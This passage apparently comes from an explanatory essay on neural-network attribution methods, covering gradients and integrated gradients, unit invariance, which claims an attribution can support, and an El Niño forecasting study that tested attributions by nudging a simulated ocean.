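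Hui and colleagues need directions because they want to know which ocean patterns lead to extreme El Niño and La Niña events. Their method combines the gradients from many training examples into one pattern for each forecast. They applied it to networks trained on output from a simulation of the Pacific, then nudged the simulation itself along those patterns. This generally produced a strong event ten months later, and nudging in the opposite direction could prevent one. The experiment uses the simulated ocean, not just the network, to test the claim a user would act on.

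They also score methods by projecting the input's deviation from the average onto the explanation and measuring how much of the predicted difference the projection reproduces. In the small example, the gradient scores 1 and IG scores 0. However, these scores depend on units. If we record $x_2$ in units half as large, IG's score falls to −0.125, so any comparison of such scores should account for the units.

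### Which claims need invariance

Whether invariance is necessary depends on what someone wants to claim.

| Claim | Under a re-encoding | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Compared with 0 °C, the temperature added 1 point" | Must stay the same | A stated rule for dividing credit when features interact |
| "The output does not respond to this feature near its current value" | Must stay the same | The gradient for tiny changes, or runs on nearby inputs |
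| "The output rises with this feature" | Must reverse if the feature's sign flips | The slope at the input |
| "Changing these features together raises the output" | The direction must change in step with the encoding | A test of the joint change |

The first two claims require invariance because they concern states of the world and the model's outputs for them, which a re-encoding does not alter. An attribution that changed with the encoding could not support the same claim in both encodings. For the last two claims, the attribution has to change with the encoding, because one that stayed the same would be wrong in one of the encodings. A claim about mechanism requires invariance only under weight changes that preserve the mechanism.

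Invariance is not sufficient for any of these claims, since the method that returns zeros is fully invariant. An attribution can support a claim only if the claim holds for every model that gets that attribution. IG meets this condition for some useful claims. For example, the dummy axiom implies that if a feature's attribution is non-zero, the model uses that feature somewhere. A zero attribution does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because the feature can raise the output on one part of the path and lower it by the same amount on another.
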